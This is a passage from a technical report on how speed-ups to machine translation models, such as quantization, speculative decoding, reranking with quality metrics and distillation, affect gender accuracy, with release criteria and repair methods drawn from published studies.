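The team should agree on a rule for stopping the release before anyone sees the results. For example, the largest acceptable loss for any group could be 5 points. If the 95% confidence interval for the loss lies entirely below 5 points in every group, the team can release the model. If it lies entirely above 5 points in any group, the team stops the release. Otherwise, the team adds test sentences, preferably with new occupations, and repeats the test. A loss that isn't statistically significant is not enough for a model to pass, because even a large loss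 may not be significant in a small test.

The 2021 results show how this would work if we assume that a tenth of the answers change and ignore the similarity between sentences about the same occupation. In Spanish, greedy search passes because its largest loss is 1.6 points, with an interval reaching about 3.8. Quantization alone needs more data because women in male-stereotyped occupations lost 4.5 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 6.7. The full combination fails in both languages. Grouping the sentences by occupation would widen all these intervals, and greedy search might then need more data too.

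The rule should also set a minimum accuracy for each group, because a model that already mistranslates nearly every reference to a woman would pass simply because its accuracy can't fall much further. Teams should always compare each release with the original slow model. If they compare it with the previous release instead, accuracy could fall 4 points every time without breaking the rule.

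## Reducing the harm while keeping the speed

If one speed-up causes most of the harm, the simplest remedy is to drop it and save time some other way. A team that can't do that can try several other repairs. Some of these lose part of the speed gain, and researchers have tested only a few of them on gender errors in translation.

| Method | Cost when translating | Evidence on gender in translation |
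|---|---|---|
| Draft with a small model and check with the full one | None | None needed if the check is exact |
| Search again for other genders and pick the right one | A second search and several analysis programs | Large gains on WinoMT |
| Pick among many translations with a quality-estimation metric | Dozens of translations per sentence | Small effects in both directions |
| Calibrate the quantizer in the affected language | None | Tested only for translation quality |
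| Keep some weights at higher precision | More memory | Not tested on translation |
| Add a bias penalty to the quantizer | None | Not tested on translation |
| Distill from several translations per sentence | None | Small gains on WinoMT |

### Drafting with a small model and checking with the full one

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by using a much smaller, faster model, the drafter, to write the next few tokens, say four. The full model then calculates its own probabilities for all four positions in one parallel pass. It checks the drafted tokens from left to right, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces the rejected token with one of its own. The drafter continues from there.

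Let *q* be the drafter's probability for a drafted token and *p* the full model's. The full model accepts the token if *p* is at least as large as *q*, and otherwise accepts it with probability *p*/*q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which *p* exceeds *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

Suppose the sentence is "My sister is a physician" and the drafter is more biased than the full model. The drafter gives *médico* a probability of 0.8 and *médica* 0.2, while the full model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The drafter proposes *médico* 80% of the time, and the full model accepts half of these proposals, or 40% of all cases. It replaces the other half with *médica*, the only word to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the full model did. In the remaining 20% of cases, the drafter proposes *médica* and the full model always accepts it. The output is therefore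 masculine 40% of the time and feminine 60%, which matches the full model's probabilities exactly.

With greedy search, the full model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself, so a biased drafter can't add gender errors. The translation is the same as without the drafter, apart from rare near-ties that flip through rounding. Errors that the full model already makes will remain, and the guarantee no longer holds if the acceptance rule is loosened to gain more speed. A team that gives up beam search to use a drafter still has to test that change.

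A biased drafter does slow translation down. In the example, the full model accepts only 60% of the drafts, so sentences about women could take longer to translate than sentences about men. In *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in speed between languages. They gave mathematics questions in several languages to a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, using a version with 0.5 billion as the drafter. The average acceptance rates of the fastest and slowest languages differed by 13%. Japanese had both the lowest acceptance rate and the fewest correct answers.

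The acceptance rate α determines how much time the method saves:

speed-up = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α) × (1 + γc))

Here γ is the number of tokens per draft, and *c* is the drafter's time per token as a fraction of the full model's. With four tokens per draft and a *c* of 0.1, an acceptance rate of 80% makes the model 2.4 times as fast, and a rate of 67% makes it 1.9 times as fast. Speakers of the language with the lower rate would wait about 28% longer for the same number of tokens.

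Sandler and colleagues also show mathematically that, if the full model predicts a language well, the acceptance rate depends mainly on how well the drafter predicts it. They therefore trained the drafter further, giving more weight to the languages in which it differed most from the full model. This reduced their measure of unfairness by 12% on average, and the extra training can't change the output because the full model stays the same. They tested mathematics, web text and open-ended answers, but not translation. A small drafter is probably also weak at translation in low-resource languages, so a team should measure the time saved separately for each language.

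### Correcting the gender after the first translation

As the tests of larger beams showed, an n-best list often contains no translation with the right gender, and the model may rank such a translation too low even when the list has one. Saunders and colleagues dealt with both problems without retraining the model. For a sentence like "The physician said that she would be late", their method works as follows:

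1. The model translates the sentence as usual, for example as *El médico dijo que llegaría tarde*.
2. A table of word forms supplies the other gender of each word that has one, here *la* for *el* and *médica* for *médico*.
3. The same model searches again, but only among combinations of these forms, and returns a new n-best list.
4. A coreference model, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, links *she* to the physician.
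5. An alignment program finds the words for "the physician" in each translation, and a grammar program determines their gender.
6. Each translation gets a point for every one of those words that has the right gender. The translation with the most points wins, and the model's own probability decides ties.

With invented probabilities, the list might look like this:

| Beginning of the translation | Model's probability | Points |
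|---|---|---|
| *El médico* | 0.200 | 0 |
| *La médica* | 0.050 | 2 |
| *La médico* | 0.004 | 1 |
| *El médica* | 0.001 | 1 |

The model on its own would output *El médico* again. The points overrule it.

These are the results on WinoMT:

| Gender accuracy (%) | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 4, untreated | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Beam 4, second search only | 59.1 | 48.3 | 47.4 |
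| Beam 4, reranking only | 65.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Beam 4, both | 76.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Beam 20, reranking only | 72.9 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beam 20, both | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

The second search achieved nothing without the reranking, because the model still scored its original translation highest. With a beam size of 20, the two steps together raised accuracy by 15 to 22 points over the untreated translations. Men's advantage in F1 fell from 38.4 to 10.9 points in Spanish and from 21.1 to 6.2 in Hebrew, and in German it became a small advantage for women. BLEU on ordinary test sets changed by at most 0.3 points.

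Beam size mattered more in Spanish and Hebrew than in German. If six words in a translation each have two forms, there are 64 combinations, and a beam of 4 returns only four of them. All four may still have the wrong gender for the physician, which could explain why the gains in Spanish and Hebrew were small with a beam of 4.

Some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary text. The reranker and WinoMT's scoring program both rely on word alignment and grammatical analysis, so the reranker tends to pick translations that the program marks as correct. The coreference model was also specially trained on short ambiguous-pronoun puzzles that resemble WinoMT's sentences. Replacing the model's answers with the true ones raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 2.8 points at a beam size of 20, but the model may make more mistakes in longer documents, and each mistake could make the reranker change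 a gender that the first translation had right.

The repair requires a second search, plus time to run the coreference model and the other programs. Saunders and colleagues note that the second search could reuse the encoder's output, and that some of the restrictions could be applied during the first search, making a second one unnecessary. A team can also limit the repair to sentences with words such as *she*, *his* or *sister*. If these sentences make up 5% of the text and the repair takes four times as long as an ordinary fast translation, the total time rises by 20%.

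The method looks well suited to a model that has become less fair after being sped up. It needs only one translation to start from, so the first search could be greedy. The feminine forms come from a table, so the second search can use them even if quantization has made them less probable. The experiments used ordinary Transformers, though, so a team would have to measure the gain on its own fast model.

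An alternative that takes more computation is to fine-tune a second model on sentences about people's occupations and use it to choose among the gendered versions. In the same tests, this gave accuracies of 79.4% in German, 62.2% in Spanish and 53.1% in Hebrew at a beam size of 4. The method without fine-tuning was more accurate in all three languages, but only with a beam size of 20. Fine-tuning and reranking together worked best, with 83.6%, 73.9% and 62.9% at a beam size of 20.

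Reranking can also use information from outside the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a news sentence about a politician called Calderon has no pronoun to indicate gender, but earlier sentences showed that Calderon was a woman, so the reranker could replace the masculine *der* ("who") with *die*. Reranking can also handle new gender-neutral forms if the translation model can produce them. When the researchers put one translation containing placeholders for such forms into a list of German translations, the reranker picked it 92% of the time.

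### Choosing among translations with a quality-estimation metric

A more common kind of reranking ignores gender and outputs whichever candidate a quality-estimation metric scores highest, which makes the metric's gender bias part of the translation system. Some entries in WMT's 2026 compression task used this method.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested eleven metrics on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. When the source didn't specify gender, most metrics scored the masculine version higher in most languages. The difference was usually small, but it can determine which translation is selected when candidates are similar in quality.

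When the sentence did state the gender, CometKiwi 22 scored the wrong version higher in 11% of cases, and it made this error 1.7 times as often for women as for men. CometKiwi 23 XXL, a newer and larger version, was wrong in 7% of cases, slightly less often for women than for men. The metrics did worse when only the previous sentence stated the gender. Even when given a translation of that sentence, CometKiwi 22 was wrong in 19% of cases, and nearly seven times as often for women as for men.

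Metrics with error rates of 7% or 11% could still improve the output of a translation model that gives the wrong gender to more than half of women in male-stereotyped jobs, if at least one candidate translation has the right gender. How well this works depends heavily on the language. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that CometKiwi 22 preferred the right gender 99% of the time in German and 95% in Arabic, but only 55% in Hindi, which is little better than chance.

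Zaranis and colleagues also measured the effect on actual translations. They had TowerInstruct translate gender-ambiguous sentences into six languages, once with greedy search and twice by sampling 50 candidates and choosing one with a metric. The last column of the table shows how much rarer feminine forms were than masculine ones, where 0 means they were equally common.

| Decoding | COMET against feminine references | COMET against masculine references | Feminine minus masculine matches |
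|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.7 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.8 |
| Best of 50, CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.5 |

Both metrics improved average quality, but one made the output slightly more masculine and the other slightly less. These changes, of 1 and 2 points, are tiny compared with the existing imbalance. Either gender was acceptable in these sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether reranking leads to more misgendering of women when the source states their gender.

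In the tests on paired translations with an open gender, CometKiwi's bias toward the masculine grew with model size and was strongest in the XXL version, the largest of the three. Yet reranking with that version gave the less masculine output. A team therefore can't predict the effect of reranking from a metric's bias score and has to test the whole system. It should also check how the system produces its candidates. The sampling in this experiment excluded every token with a probability below 2%, so a feminine form that needed one of those tokens could never reach the metric.

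The metrics show the same gender stereotypes as the translation models. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) compared masculine and feminine translations of 8,771 texts about people in many occupations, whose gender the source did not indicate. It covered 33 language pairs, and all ten metrics gave the two versions significantly different scores. The metrics favored the masculine most for jobs such as ship's engineer and plumber, and the feminine most for jobs such as fashion model, child care worker and midwife. The masculine preferences were stronger, and even the tenth-largest was about twice the size of the largest feminine one.

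The directions of these preferences are more reliable than their reported sizes, which are harder to interpret. Filandrianos and colleagues express each difference as a percentage of the metric's range of scores, but the average difference for one metric is 104% of that range, which would be impossible if the range covered all the individual scores.

Jang and colleagues tried to correct the metrics themselves. In their system, a language model looks for gender cues and writes versions of the translation with other genders. An ordinary metric scores all the versions, and the language model also gives a score of its own. The more the metric's scores suggest bias, the more weight the language model's score gets:

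weight = B / (1 + B)

When the source does not specify gender, *B* is five times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the masculine version scores 0.80 and the feminine 0.76, *B* is 0.2 and the language model's score has a weight of one sixth.

This raised the share of correct gender preferences in Hindi from 55% to 74% with CometKiwi 22 as the ordinary metric. The scores also agreed better with human judgments of English–German translations. But the system may call a language model several times for each translation, so using it on 50 candidates per sentence would take far more time than most speed-ups save. Jang and colleagues intend it for evaluation, where it could help a team compare a fast and a slow model.

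Reranking would take less computation if the system first used the method of Saunders and colleagues to keep only the candidates with the right gender, and then used the metric to choose among them. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Quantizing more carefully

The remaining methods change the fast model itself, so they need no extra steps during translation. The easiest is to change the quantizer's calibration text. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita calibrated GGUF versions of Llama 3.1 8B on either English or Bengali text, then used them to translate between English and French and between English and Bengali, in both directions. The choice of calibration language changed COMET by at most 0.2 points at 4 bits, but calibrating in Bengali helped at 2 bits.

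Calibration in the wrong language therefore doesn't explain why the 4-bit GGUF version lost about 4 points from Bengali into English. The experiment covered only one model and one quantizer, which uses the calibration text only to decide which weights matter most. The text could have a larger effect in a quantizer that also uses it to set the range of the activations. Adding sentences about female mechanics and male nurses to the calibration text would take just as little effort, but these tests don't show whether it would reduce gender errors.

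Another approach is to leave the most important weights unrounded. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) measured how strongly each weight affects the difference in probability between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence. They subtracted the weight's effect on ordinary text to get a fairness score, and calculated a similar score for safety. They kept the 60% of weights with the highest combined scores at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4.

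The average is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, more than in a plain 8-bit model. The results don't clearly justify the extra memory. One test measured how well a model recognizes toxic comments that mention particular social groups, where 0.5 is the level of guessing:

| Version | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.487 | 0.739 |
| Plain 4-bit | 0.412 | 0.732 |
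| 4-bit with 60% of weights protected | 0.477 | 0.743 |
| Plain 8-bit integer | 0.483 | 0.737 |

Protecting the weights repaired most of the damage in Gemma, but plain 8-bit quantization did slightly less damage overall. Even before quantization, Gemma also did no better than guessing. Llama's result is more promising. It still scored 0.743 with only 20% of its weights protected, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, although its accuracy on a set of safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

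Al Hakim and colleagues tested stereotypes, question answering and safety in several languages, but not translation. A version of their method for translation could look for the weights that matter most for feminine forms. The attention heads that respond to *he* and *she* would be an obvious place to start, because switching them off damaged feminine forms much more than masculine ones in the study of translation-tuned models described earlier.

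Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, changed the rounding itself. Ordinary GPTQ rounds the weights of a layer in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Its goal is to keep the layer's output close to the original. Fair-GPTQ uses pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical, and minimizes

error on the first sentence + error on the second + α × difference between the layer's outputs for the two

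All the terms are squared. A larger α pushes the model harder to treat the two sentences alike.

With the penalty, the 4-bit version of Mistral 7B Instruct correctly answered "unknown" to 58.9% of questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, compared with 33.3% after ordinary GPTQ and 35.6% before quantization. Both 4-bit versions took 4.57 milliseconds per token, against 10.25 for the original. The penalty lowered accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from 62.3% to 60.6%. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the share of correct "unknown" answers to 75.5%, but the share fell to 39.5% at 0.5. In the base version of Mistral, the penalty gave no improvement on these questions.

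The same penalty could do harm in translation. Proskurina and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentences "He is good at math" and "She is good at math", to which a fair language model should assign about the same probability. But a translator into Spanish has to treat *he* and *she* differently, because the pronoun determines whether "doctor" becomes *médico* or *médica*. Making the layer's outputs for the two pronouns more alike could weaken the signal needed to produce the feminine form. A version for translation would have to preserve that difference and instead reduce the occupation's influence on the choice of gender.

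### Distilling from several translations

In distillation, the student usually learns from only the teacher's best translation of each sentence, found by beam search. This leaves out much of what the teacher has learned. Suppose the teacher gives *médica* a probability of 0.4 when the sentence mentions a lady and 0.05 when it doesn't. If the most probable translation is masculine in both cases, the student's training data won't show that "lady" makes a difference. Ten sampled translations of each sentence would include about four feminine ones in the first case and hardly any in the second.

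*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* tested this idea with a version of NLLB-200 as the teacher and students about 5% of its size. These are the WinoMT results for two target languages, scored by contrastive conditioning:

| Gender accuracy (%) | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| Student, one beam-search translation | 49.2 | 49.4 |
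| Student, ten beam-search translations | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Student, ten sampled translations | 51.7 | 50.5 |

Ordinary distillation lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Using ten sampled translations recovered about two thirds of the loss in Swahili (2.5 points) and one third in Igbo (1.1 points). If we ignore the pairing of the sentences, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 1.1 points, so the gain in Swahili is fairly convincing, but the gain in Igbo could be chance.

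Contrastive conditioning is a doubtful measure for these languages, and here the same model served as both teacher and evaluator. A test with Spanish or German would show much more clearly whether the method helps women in male-stereotyped jobs.

The students are equally fast whichever translations they learn from, so only training takes extra computation. Training on several translations also improved general quality in most translation directions with only 100,000 source sentences. With a million sentences, sampling no longer consistently beat ten translations from beam search, but several translations still worked better than one.

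The type of sampling could matter for gender, although the two types the researchers used had the same accuracy in the table. Top-*k* sampling chooses among the ten most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling, in the researchers' setup, chooses among the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than 0.7. If the masculine form has a probability of 0.75, top-*p* never produces the feminine form, while top-*k* produces it about a quarter of the time.

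Filtering the training data with a quality-estimation metric could undo the benefit. When Zaranis and colleagues used CometKiwi 23 XXL with a typical threshold to filter English–Italian translations that were equally good in both genders, 75% of the masculine versions passed but only 63% of the feminine ones did. A team that filters its distillation data should therefore count the feminine and masculine translations left for each occupation before training the student.
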